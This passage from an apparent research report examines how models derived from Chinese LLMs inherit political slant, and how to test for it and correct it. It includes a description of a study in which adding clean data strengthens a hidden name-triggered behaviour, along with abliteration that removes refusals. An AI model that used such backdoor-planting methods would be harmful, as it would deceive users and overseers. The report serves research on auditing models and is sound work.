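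The test should cover the product's own language, the main language of the base model's originator, and English. In Yang and colleagues' data, 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts had state-aligned framing, against 5.9% for English prompts. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also separates Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Another language can matter for a particular subject. CEPA, a think tank, describes an audit by Policy Genome in which DeepSeek answered questions about the Ukraine war mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points.

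Models choose their words partly at random, so testers should also run each prompt more than once. Yang and colleagues ran everything three times, and the rate of state-aligned framing typically varied by little more than a percentage point between runs. Testers with a fixed budget will therefore probably learn more from adding topics than from adding repeats.

The tester should run the downloaded weights, at the precision the product uses, rather than query the originator's service, which may filter answers. DeepSeek's service gave Qiu and colleagues no answer on twelve topics, and on four of these it returned an error message about risky content. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that R1's answers about China stood out from other models' when they came from DeepSeek's own service, but not when they came from a copy on Amazon's cloud. This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding of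 heavy censorship in the downloadable R1. The difference may be because the two teams used different questions, or because Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method misses weaker slants. It also helps to run the derivative both with and without the product's system prompt, since users see the answers given with the prompt, while those given without it are closer to what remains in the weights.

### Scoring the answers

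A slanted model may refuse a question, state something false, leave out an essential fact, or present accurate facts in a misleading way. Scorers should record these separately, because a method that catches one can miss another almost entirely.

Refusals are the easiest kind of slant to find. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of them in Yang and colleagues' data, and three experts who labelled 200 sample answers agreed almost perfectly on which were refusals (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The same search caught only 4.6% of state-aligned framing, because those answers usually contain no refusal phrase, as when a model describes the column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade".

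Counting only refusals can give the wrong trend. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that accept images, Yang and colleagues found that refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% while state-aligned framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. A tester using a keyword list to detect refusals would have concluded that the models were becoming freer. The models differ in size and design, so a change in Alibaba's training policy may not fully explain the shift.

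To catch false statements and omissions, the tester needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain, written before the test. A model judge can check each answer against the list, and a human expert can settle doubtful cases. The raw number of failures is a poor measure of slant. In Yang and colleagues' study, 84.7% of answers either lacked an expected fact or contained a false one, mostly because of omissions unrelated to slant. The non-Chinese models failed this check slightly more often than the Chinese ones. The type of failure was more informative. Among failing answers that also had state-aligned framing, 57.0% invented or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9% of the other failing answers.

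Some models show their reasoning before they answer, so testers can also look for omissions by comparing the reasoning with the answer. Qiu and colleagues found 72 topics on which R1's reasoning used the topic's key words but its final answer used none of them. This happened on none of the controls.

Judging framing requires a reader who understands the subject. Yang and colleagues gave two model judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a written rubric and compared their judgments with the majority view of three experts. When a judge flagged an answer, the experts agreed 86% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 95% for GPT-5.5. But each judge missed more than half of the answers that the experts flagged. Agreement among the experts on framing was only 0.39, so a single human reader is not a reliable standard either.

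### How much of the slant remains

Let B be the base model's gap, meaning its rate of refused or slanted answers on sensitive prompts minus its rate on controls. Let D be the same gap for the derivative and U the gap for the unrelated model. The share of the base model's slant that remains in the derivative is

(D − U) ÷ (B − U)

A result of 100% means the derivative has kept all the slant, and 0% means it is no more slanted than the unrelated model. Subtracting U corrects for answers that scorers would mark as slanted in any model.

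Suppose a tester puts 300 sensitive prompts and 300 controls to each model and gets these invented results:

| Model | Refused | Slanted answer | Total | Total on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 12% | 42% | 4% |
| Derivative | 2% | 16% | 18% | 3% |
| Unrelated | 1% | 5% | 6% | 3% |

The gaps are 38, 15 and 3 points, so the share remaining is (15 − 3) ÷ (38 − 3), or 34%. With this many prompts, random variation alone gives a 95% range of about 18% to 50%, so a developer should hesitate to claim that a correction method that leaves 30% is better than one that leaves 40%.

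The total also combines two opposite changes. Retraining cut refusals from 30% of the sensitive prompts to 2%, but slanted answers rose from 12% of prompts to 16%. They rose because the derivative answered more prompts; the share of answers that were slanted barely changed, from 17% in the base model to 16% in the derivative. A developer who measured only refusals would have reported that the problem was almost gone.

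Scoring errors can distort the share. Suppose a judge catches every refusal but misses half of the slanted answers from every model. In the example above, the share would fall from 34% to about 20%, because the derivative's gap consists mostly of slanted answers and the base model's mostly of refusals. If the tester applies the formula to slanted answers alone, the same error halves B, D and U, so it doesn't change the share. But if retraining makes the slant subtler, the judge will miss more of it in the derivative, and the share will be too low.

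The formula also needs a base model with a clear slant. If B is close to U, the tester is dividing by a number close to zero, and a reassuring result for the derivative may only mean that the questions were too easy. Trying the questions on a deliberately slanted model is a useful check. Arbabi and Kerschbaum made four such models by fine-tuning a small Llama model on answers about China. DeepSeek's chatbot supplied 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers, and a Claude model supplied the rest. Their measure rose steadily with DeepSeek's share.

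### What a clean result proves

If a model refuses a proportion p of all questions of a certain kind, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 prompts, this chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so a tester who sees no refusals can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no refusals.

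The true uncertainty is often larger. If the 300 prompts are ten wordings of each of 30 topics, and the model either refuses a topic or doesn't, the tester has only 30 independent observations. Even if the model refuses none of the 30, it could still refuse nearly 10% of topics overall. For framing, Opus 4.7 caught 44% of the cases identified by Yang and colleagues' experts. A judge that misses as many could flag nothing in 300 answers when the true rate is over 2%.

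These calculations apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. A model can also behave normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word, name or format. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied one way this can arise. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on number sequences from a copy of the same model that had been instructed to answer only in German. The sequences contained no German, but every request for them mentioned the same user name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training with many ordinary sequences added, requested under other names or none. This time, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned the original name, and never on the control prompts.

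Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples provide a contrast. Without them, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot connect German with the name in particular. From the ordinary examples, the model can learn that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. A modifier who mixes clean data into someone else's training set could therefore strengthen a hidden behaviour. Checking either set alone would not reveal this, so the modifier has to test the finished model.

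Even then, a test will probably miss a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. There are far too many possible names, phrases and formats to try them all. Testers can improve their odds by using real prompts from the product and varying details such as the user's name, occupation and location. A prompt that only resembles the trigger may also produce some of the hidden behaviour, as one did in another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

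None of this is evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a political trigger. But an ordinary feature of a conversation, such as its language, can act as one even if nobody intended it. For example, a model that repeats state narratives only in Chinese will pass any test in English.

### What a test costs

The cost of the test depends mostly on how much human work it needs. Suppose a tester writes prompts on 60 sensitive topics, with five wordings per topic, and adds a matched control for each, making 600 prompts. Running every prompt three times in each of three languages produces 5,400 answers per model, or 16,200 for the derivative, the base and the unrelated model. The estimate below assumes that experts cost $75 an hour and that generating and judging one answer takes 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) at $10 per million.

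| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts and lists of expected facts | 60 topics, 2 hours each | $9,000 |
| Translation and checking | 600 prompts, 2 further languages, 3 minutes each | $4,500 |
| Generating and judging answers | 16,200 answers | $650 |
| Human reading | 600 answers, 3 readers, 4 minutes each | $9,000 |

The total cost is about $23,000, of which computing is under 3%. Hosting a very large model privately would raise the computing cost. A start-up with one product might find $23,000 hard to justify, but it is a small sum for a company like Harvey.

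Sharing the test materials would greatly reduce the cost of testing another derivative of the same base, because the tester could reuse the prompts, the translations and the other two models' answers. Running the new derivative would cost about $220, and having three people read 200 of its answers would cost $3,000. The prompts would need updating from time to time, and if the whole set were public, a developer could train a model to pass the test.

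### Tests by governments and developers

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a test for Chinese state narratives. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's service can't explain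 the difference.

CAISI has since expanded the questions and the list of narratives, and warns against comparing new scores with old ones. Its latest published narrative results, from December 2025, are for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The score is the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers align with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, level with DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English, and its scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal.

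CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but by that definition a model that refused every question might score close to zero. In an earlier US government exercise, officials separately scored whether Qwen 3 and R1 engaged with a question and, if they did, how closely they followed Beijing's line, according to a memo seen by Reuters and described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*.

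More recent government assessments have focused on other risks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards but not narratives. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cyber capabilities. Harvey has built on both models but can't get a narrative score for either from these assessments.

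American developers test their own models for a different kind of slant, between left and right in US politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

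Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help with opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, and a grader checks whether the two responses are equally detailed and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic later reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

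Llama 4's low score matters for inheritance because developers can build on that model. But Anthropic competes with Meta and used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. GPT-5 also graded the responses and agreed with Sonnet on 92% of individual judgements, though their results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If that explains the difference, Sonnet's lower score is probably more accurate.

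A good score on either test is only weak evidence that a model is even-handed on Chinese politics. Waight and colleagues found that Claude models describe some governments more favourably in those countries' national languages. Fortune's coverage of their work also mentions Anthropic's 94% result. Both results can be true, because Anthropic's test mainly covers US politics. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so a tester could keep the method and write new pairs of prompts on Chinese politics, such as a request to argue for Taiwan's independence and another to argue for unification.

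### Whose answer is the reference?

Each of these tests depends on someone's judgment of what a good answer is. Yang and colleagues based theirs on the documented record. They wrote down the expected facts for each image in advance and flagged an answer only if its framing favoured the official account relative to those facts. This works well where the evidence is strong. For example, a model that calls a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational skills education and training center" misleads users regardless of their views on China.

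Interpreting the answers is harder. Yang and colleagues told their judges that a balanced tone does not excuse an answer that promotes the official narrative. The rule is meant to catch false balance, but a judge could also apply it to an answer that fairly reports Beijing's position. The Chinese models produced state-aligned framing 3.2 times as often as the others by Opus 4.7's labels, and 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's labels and by the human majority. The Chinese models had the higher rate in each case, but the size of the difference depends heavily on who judges the answers.

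Questions about Taiwan's sovereignty mix facts with a verdict. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) grades models out of ten on the topic, and all six Chinese models failed. R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English, and its visible reasoning included the sentence "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". This is good evidence of a slant, because the model was following an official line instead of weighing the question. But a benchmark on sovereignty also risks rewarding the opposite verdict. Taiwan governs itself, Beijing claims it, and most governments do not formally recognise it as a state. A fairer test would check whether an answer includes those three facts, without requiring a conclusion.

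Arbabi and Kerschbaum measure how far a model's answers differ in meaning from those of a group of other models, so they don't need reference answers. They acknowledge that a different group, such as one with more Eastern models, could give different results. A model can also stand out because it is right and the others are wrong. If the whole group shares a slant, as Western models may to some extent when used in Chinese, the method can't detect it.

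Paired requests let the tester check for slant without deciding which side is right. They work well for questions of value, such as how much a government should spend on healthcare, but badly for questions of fact, because a model that argued equally well for and against the existence of the Xinjiang camps would get full marks. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but applying that standard requires someone to decide where consensus exists.

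Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, accept that an assessor's background will influence how they judge hard cases, such as where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They propose a minimum standard based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes access to information and to which virtually all states are formally committed. This standard gives a tester good grounds to fault a model that withholds what happened in Beijing in 1989, but much less guidance on how a model should describe Taiwan's status.

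Who runs the test also matters. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make the results wrong. China's national standard has much the same design, but counts harm to the national image as a fault.

Disagreement about political questions matters less when testing for inheritance than when testing for political bias in general, because the formula for the remaining share only requires scorers to apply one standard to all three models. Two people who disagree about Taiwan could agree that a derivative keeps a third of its base model's distinctive answers, and still disagree about whether that is a defect. They would also have to agree on which topics to include, and no choice of topics is neutral.

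The tester can at least disclose these choices by publishing a sample of the prompts, the expected facts with the evidence for them, and the scoring rules. Recruiting readers from several countries, including mainland China and Taiwan, and reporting each group's scores separately would also help. If all the groups find an answer misleading, the originator will struggle to dismiss the result as foreign bias. If their judgments split along national lines, a single pass or fail would hide that split, which is the test's most useful finding.

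## What tests of derivative models have found

Few researchers have tested derivative models for inherited slant, and most of them did not ask each derivative and its base model the same questions. The largest set of numbers comes from Japan, where several companies have adapted Qwen to Japanese. Most of the other evidence consists of case studies, which illustrate what an inherited slant looks like but not how common it is.

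### Japanese models built on Qwen

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek models by the end of July 2025. Some count as "domestic base models" in projects backed by the Japanese government, so a buyer could easily assume they are entirely Japanese.

The researchers tested 25 models: 17 Chinese models, four unnamed Japanese derivatives of Qwen, and four versions of Meta's Llama. They took 300 questions from a simulated safety test that the China Electronics Standardization Institute and Fudan University had published for Chinese developers. The questions concerned overthrowing the state, harming national security or the national image, and splitting the country. The researchers asked them in Simplified Chinese, told the models to answer in Chinese, and limited each answer to 100 tokens.

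Ito and Takaguchi scored the 7,500 answers by searching them for set phrases. They counted phrases like "sorry" or "cannot answer" as refusals, and phrases like "as an AI language model" as reservations. On average, the Chinese models refused or expressed a reservation on 40.7% of the questions, the Japanese derivatives on 11.7% and the Llama models on 5.8%.

These averages hide large differences. Two of the derivatives scored 0%, one scored 11% and one scored 35.7%. The Chinese models varied even more, and separating Qwen from the rest changes the comparison:

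| Models | Number tested | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 9 | 54% | 30% | 67% |
| Other Chinese models | 8 | 26% | 0% | 66% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 12% | 0% | 36% |
| Meta's Llama | 4 | 6% | 0% | 21% |

The derivatives all descend from Qwen, so 54% is a better benchmark for them than 40.7%, and by that measure most of the refusals had gone. But the four models from Baichuan, another Chinese company, also averaged 12%, and nobody outside China had retrained them. A 12% rate therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost a slant, kept part of one or never refused much.

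The content of the answers is better evidence of inheritance. Asked how to support "divisive actions" in Taiwan's democratic movement online, the derivative that scored 11% cited the Chinese constitution and answered that "Taiwan is an inseparable part of China". Asked how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, the derivative that scored 35.7% called the independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Both answers are much more likely to have come from Qwen than from a Japanese start-up's own choices.

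As quoted, neither answer contains any of the phrases that Ito and Takaguchi searched for, so their scoring probably counted both as ordinary answers. The refusal rates could therefore miss a lot of slant, including in the two derivatives that scored 0%. The 100-token limit makes this worse, because a refusal usually comes in the first sentence, but an answer can start neutrally and reach the official line only after the cutoff. But Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers from those two derivatives and found that much of the political character had gone.

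The opposite error is also possible, because many of the questions ask for help with deception or incitement. Llama 2 13B scored 21.3%, and one of its refusals included the words "I cannot use social media to distort historical facts", which looks like ordinary American caution about misuse. Some of the derivatives' refusals may have the same cause, but there is no way to tell how many without matched questions about other countries.

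A low score can also mean that a model never learned to refuse. Baichuan 7B, a Chinese model, and Llama 13B both scored 0%, and Llama 13B sometimes responded to a question with loosely related text instead of an answer. Companies often build derivatives from a model that has had pretraining but no post-training, and such a derivative might never have learned to refuse. Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why two of the derivatives scored 0% and the other two did not. The companies had continued pretraining all four on Japanese text, so that step alone doesn't explain the difference.

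Ito and Takaguchi did not name the derivatives they tested, so nobody else can repeat the test on the same models or work out how much of its base model's rate a derivative kept. Japanese companies have built on both Qwen 14B, which scored 64.7%, and Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 44.7%. The derivative that scored 35.7% kept about 55% of its base's rate if it was built on Qwen 14B, and about 80% if it was built on Qwen 2.5 32B.

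The test was in Chinese, but these companies' customers would mostly write in Japanese. The language of the question makes a large difference for some models. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same questions about 37 countries and territories in English and Mandarin. On the ten most affected topics, content about China substantially displaced the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at roughly 14% in both languages. The Japanese derivatives might well do better in Japanese than in Chinese, but each model would need to be tested.

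### Abeja and NurAI

In a study for the China Media Project, Colville and colleagues tested derivatives in the languages of their users. They examined models from ten companies, some of which make original Chinese models and some of which build on them. None of the models was completely free of information guidance.

The study is qualitative and reports no rates. The researchers read the answers for typical features of Chinese official messaging, and asked a question three times if they had reasonable doubt about the first answer. They use "hard propaganda" for a short, firm statement of the government's position, often in official slogans, and "soft propaganda" for what looks like a normal chatbot answer but plays down criticism or frames it as bias. The finding "none completely free" is easy to reach, since one guided answer is enough to fail a model, and the study reports no comparable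 results for American models. Some of those might have failed too, given how favourably GPT and Claude models described the Chinese government when Waight and colleagues questioned them in Chinese.

The clearest case is the model from Abeja, the Japanese company whose chatbot identified Alibaba Cloud as its developer. Abeja is publicly listed, its backers include Google and Nvidia, and it has received 100 million yen in government grants to develop new models. When the researchers asked its model in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations but added the Chinese government's claim that no violations had occurred. After several attempts, it also answered in Chinese. One response included the statement "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".

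Small changes to a question produced very different answers. Japan administers the Senkaku Islands, which China claims under the name Diaoyu. When the researchers used only the Japanese name, Abeja's model described the islands as under Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, it described them as inalienable Chinese territory since ancient times. A Japanese developer who tested only with the Japanese name would have missed the problem.

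Abeja built its model on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Colville and colleagues also tested, mainly in English. The Qwen model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre but followed the Chinese Communist Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. Abeja's model also gave official answers about religious freedom, and very likely inherited them from Qwen. However, the two sets of questions were in different languages, so comparing the answers can't show how much of the slant Abeja's training removed.

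NurAI is a harder case to interpret. Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company that operates government e-services, built it on DeepSeek-V3 with technical help from DeepSeek staff and markets it to Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. When the researchers asked in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", NurAI gave balanced information. When they changed "its" to "it's", it answered that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

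Colville and colleagues think the typing error made the model revert to its base training. This is plausible, because Zetrix's training examples probably contained few such errors and may therefore have had less effect on prompts with them. But the result could also be chance. If NurAI gave the official line on this question half the time, whatever the punctuation, a tester who asked once each way would see a balanced answer followed by a slanted one a quarter of the time. If the tester asked three times each way, the chance of three balanced answers followed by three slanted ones would be 1 in 64. The study doesn't give counts for this pair of prompts, but it mentions that other retrained models also reverted after a typing error, which makes chance less likely.

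Switching from English to Malay or Indonesian made some of NurAI's answers more balanced and others less so. It answered some questions with hard propaganda in English but gave more balanced answers, citing Western news sources, in Malay and Indonesian. But when asked about China's international reputation, it gave only positive points in those two languages. It also named different countries as the owner of an area that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all claim, depending on the language of the prompt.

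Not all of this behaviour is inherited. When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, NurAI gave an answer that cited an "Islamic perspective" recognising the One-China principle. The Islamic part is unlikely to have come from DeepSeek, and Zetrix may or may not have intended the combination. On China's human rights record, NurAI's answers in Malay and Indonesian listed accusations alongside statements from the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The only visible sources were two Indonesian news organisations that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. The researchers could test NurAI only as a hosted service, so some of the slant could have come from its sources or standing instructions rather than DeepSeek's weights.

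Colville and colleagues found a similar dependence on language in a model that a Singapore government programme built on Qwen3. It repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not others. The version they cite stores its weights at eight bits. Since Rager and colleagues saw censorship return in an eight-bit copy of a corrected model, the Singaporean model is worth checking at full precision before judging how well its retraining worked.

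### Slants that favour other governments

A derivative of a Chinese model can also protect a government other than China's. Colville and colleagues asked K2-Think, which a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5, about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen. In English, the model gave the facts. In Arabic, it called the same information unreliable, noted that the UAE government denies any wrongdoing, and recommended investigating the allegations "objectively".

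In early 2025, Indian companies built models on DeepSeek that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. *Guided Intelligence* covers this case in only one sentence, so it is hard to say how consistent the refusals were or what caused them.

Colville and colleagues present these as cases of countries using free Chinese models to control information for their own purposes, which would mean the slant was added rather than inherited. In the UAE case, though, it may have been inherited indirectly. The researchers noticed that K2-Think defended the UAE in the kind of language the Chinese government uses, and training a model to deflect criticism of one government could teach it to deflect criticism of governments in general. CEIAS found official Chinese messaging in answers about other countries, but this is only a loose parallel because those models mostly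 recited China's own positions and did not defend the other country.

*Guided Intelligence* does not report how the original Qwen2.5 answers questions about the same prisons in Arabic and English. That comparison would provide strong evidence of where the slant came from. If the original model gave the same two answers, the university probably did not add the slant, but if it described the abuses in both languages, someone introduced the slant later.

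### Nvidia's hosted copy of DeepSeek R1

Some companies offer a Chinese model to their customers unchanged. Nvidia announced on 30 January 2025 that it would offer DeepSeek R1 through NIM, its software for running AI models, at $4,500 per processor per year. It promoted the service on security and data privacy. The China Media Project tested the trial version soon afterwards and found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the model. One answer about Taiwan described reunification with China as "an unstoppable trend no force can prevent".

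This copy of R1 is not a derivative, since its behaviour is DeepSeek's own. But a business buying it from Nvidia might assume that an American supplier had checked the model's answers as well as its security. In its product information, Nvidia described trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" and left adaptation to the developers who used the service. It did warn that R1 contained "societal biases", which it attributed to text from the internet.

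The China Media Project calls that explanation misleading because it makes the bias sound accidental. The criticism seems mostly fair, since R1 repeated official positions far more consistently than web text alone would probably make it do. Internet text can still carry a state's slant without any developer intending it, as the experiments with scripted news show. A customer who read only Nvidia's warning would have had no particular reason to test the model on Taiwan. Nvidia declined to comment.

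The test covered one trial version in early 2025, so it doesn't show how Nvidia's current service behaves. Results from one host also may not apply to another. Colville and colleagues advise testers to use a single host throughout, because different hosts sometimes run different versions of the same model.

### "Uncensored" derivatives of Qwen and Nvidia models

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, an October 2026 audit by Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, directly compares derivatives with their base models. Ko tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, alongside "abliterated" versions of each, which other people had edited to stop them from refusing requests.

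Ko wrote or borrowed pairs of opposing statements, such as "Taiwan is not under the jurisdiction of the PRC" and "Taiwan belongs to the PRC", and asked each model whether each statement was true. The score for a pair is

P(yes to Taiwan's side) − P(yes to Beijing's side)

where P is the probability that the model answers yes. A score of +1 means the model always takes Taiwan's side and −1 means it always takes Beijing's. A model that says yes to everything scores zero. On 16 pairs about sovereignty, the average scores were:

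| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |

The two Chinese versions had the same wording, one in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and the other in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. All four models scored at least +0.92 on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea in every script, so the differences in the table are not due to the models being weak in Simplified Chinese.

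In Qwen, the edit removed refusals completely but reduced the slant only partly. The original refused 23 of 27 requests about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the derivative refused none. The derivative still sometimes used the Chinese government's names for the events, such as "political turmoil", as if they were neutral. It also answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English.

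With Bolt as the unrelated model, the formula puts the share of slant remaining at 58% for Traditional Chinese, 49% for Simplified Chinese and 51% for English. These figures are rough, partly because Bolt is an imperfect comparison. Nvidia trained it partly on data generated with Chinese developers' models, and it has its own tilt in Simplified Chinese.

That tilt is large on some statements. The original Bolt answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. The data from Chinese models might be responsible, but ordinary web text could have had the same effect. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that pages mentioning Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional ones. The abliterated version of Bolt inherited the tilt almost unchanged from the original,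 an American model.

Bolt also inherited evasive behaviour, which remained after refusals were removed. When Ko asked its two versions in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan independence, 8 of the 12 answers were a single sentence identifying the model as a language model trained by Nvidia researchers. Because the sentence names Nvidia, it most likely comes from Nvidia's post-training.

The numbers depend a good deal on Ko's wording. Replacing "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" cut the original Bolt's 0.91 to 0.23 and raised the average score of every model in every script, but the difference between scripts remained. The scoring also counts Taiwan's constitutional position as the better answer, which many readers would dispute. All four models were compressed to about two bits per weight, which may have affected their answers. Neither problem weakens the main comparison much,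 because Ko tested both models in each pair on the same statements and at nearly the same precision.

Ko's pilot study shows the risk of drawing conclusions from case studies. Ko asked each question once, and when asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan was part of the PRC, the original Bolt answered no and the abliterated version answered yes. Ko first concluded that removing refusals had exposed a hidden pro-Beijing slant, but the full study showed that this was wrong. The probability of a yes had risen only from 0.42 to 0.60, and the abliterated model had become more likely to agree with statements on both sides. Some of the striking answers from Abeja's model and NurAI might also look less striking if each question were repeated a hundred times.

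### Chinese and American starting points

These tests show that a derivative of a Chinese model can keep part of its base's slant after a foreign developer has retrained or edited it. The amount varies greatly between derivatives and between languages. Two of the Japanese models seem to have lost most of the slant, and the abliterated Qwen in Ko's results lost about half of it, so the results don't support treating every derivative as a copy of its base.

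In CTGT's experiment, the student model showed no sign of its DeepSeek teacher's censorship. It had started from OpenAI's weights and learned only finance from DeepSeek. The derivatives of Qwen and DeepSeek models started from Chinese weights, and many of their answers still resembled those of their Chinese bases. In both cases the starting weights seem to have mattered more than the later training, so the results conflict much less than the headlines about them suggest.

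*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) offers weak support for this reading. Chen gave 300 political prompts to six models, including R1 and a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 0.359 for bias and the Llama derivative scored 0.246, close to the 0.238 of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The bias score combines partisanship, emotional tone, relevance and objectivity, so a lower score does not necessarily mean less sympathy for Beijing. Chen also did not test the original Llama.

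The main exception is the larger Llama derivative that Rager and colleagues tested, which had learned to refuse questions on Chinese political topics, so starting from American weights does not guarantee that a derivative will be free of such refusals.

A model from the Californian company Bespoke Labs is closer to what worries many developers. Bespoke Labs trained Bespoke-Stratos-32B on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, and Colville and colleagues describe the company's models as built from both Qwen and DeepSeek. When the China Media Project asked about Taiwan in Chinese and English, the model recommended an open mind and then stated that Taiwan is an integral part of Chinese territory. The slant could have come from the Qwen weights, the DeepSeek outputs or both. Training the same Qwen model on similar data from an American teacher and comparing the two models would help show which. Until then,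 CTGT's result offers little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes Qwen on financial data, because its model would start with Qwen's slant already in the weights.

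## Retraining and other corrections: methods, results and cost

A developer who finds a slant in a derivative model can retrain it, alter the numbers it computes as it runs, give it standing instructions, or let it read outside sources before it answers. All four approaches have changed how Chinese models answer political questions. In published results, they work best on refusals and much less well on framing, and some corrections have damaged the model's other behaviour.

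### Perplexity's R1 1776

The best-documented correction is R1 1776, the retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity runs an AI search engine, so R1's evasions were a commercial problem. In an example eWeek reported, R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price and responded by restating China's claim to Taiwan. The retrained model gave a financial analysis, including the risk of Chinese retaliation against American firms.

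Perplexity first had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to the company's account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. It used the topics to build a multilingual classifier that recognises questions likely to trigger censorship. It then ran the classifier over questions from users who had given permission and kept those flagged with high confidence, which produced 40,000 prompts in several languages.

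Perplexity then had to find a good answer to each prompt, with the reasoning behind it. It described this as one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose its exact sources, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Finally, Perplexity trained R1 on the prompts and answers.

Using real questions makes the training match what people ask. But the classifier could only find questions related to the experts' 300 topics, so this method could easily miss the kind of official messaging that CEIAS found in answers about other countries.

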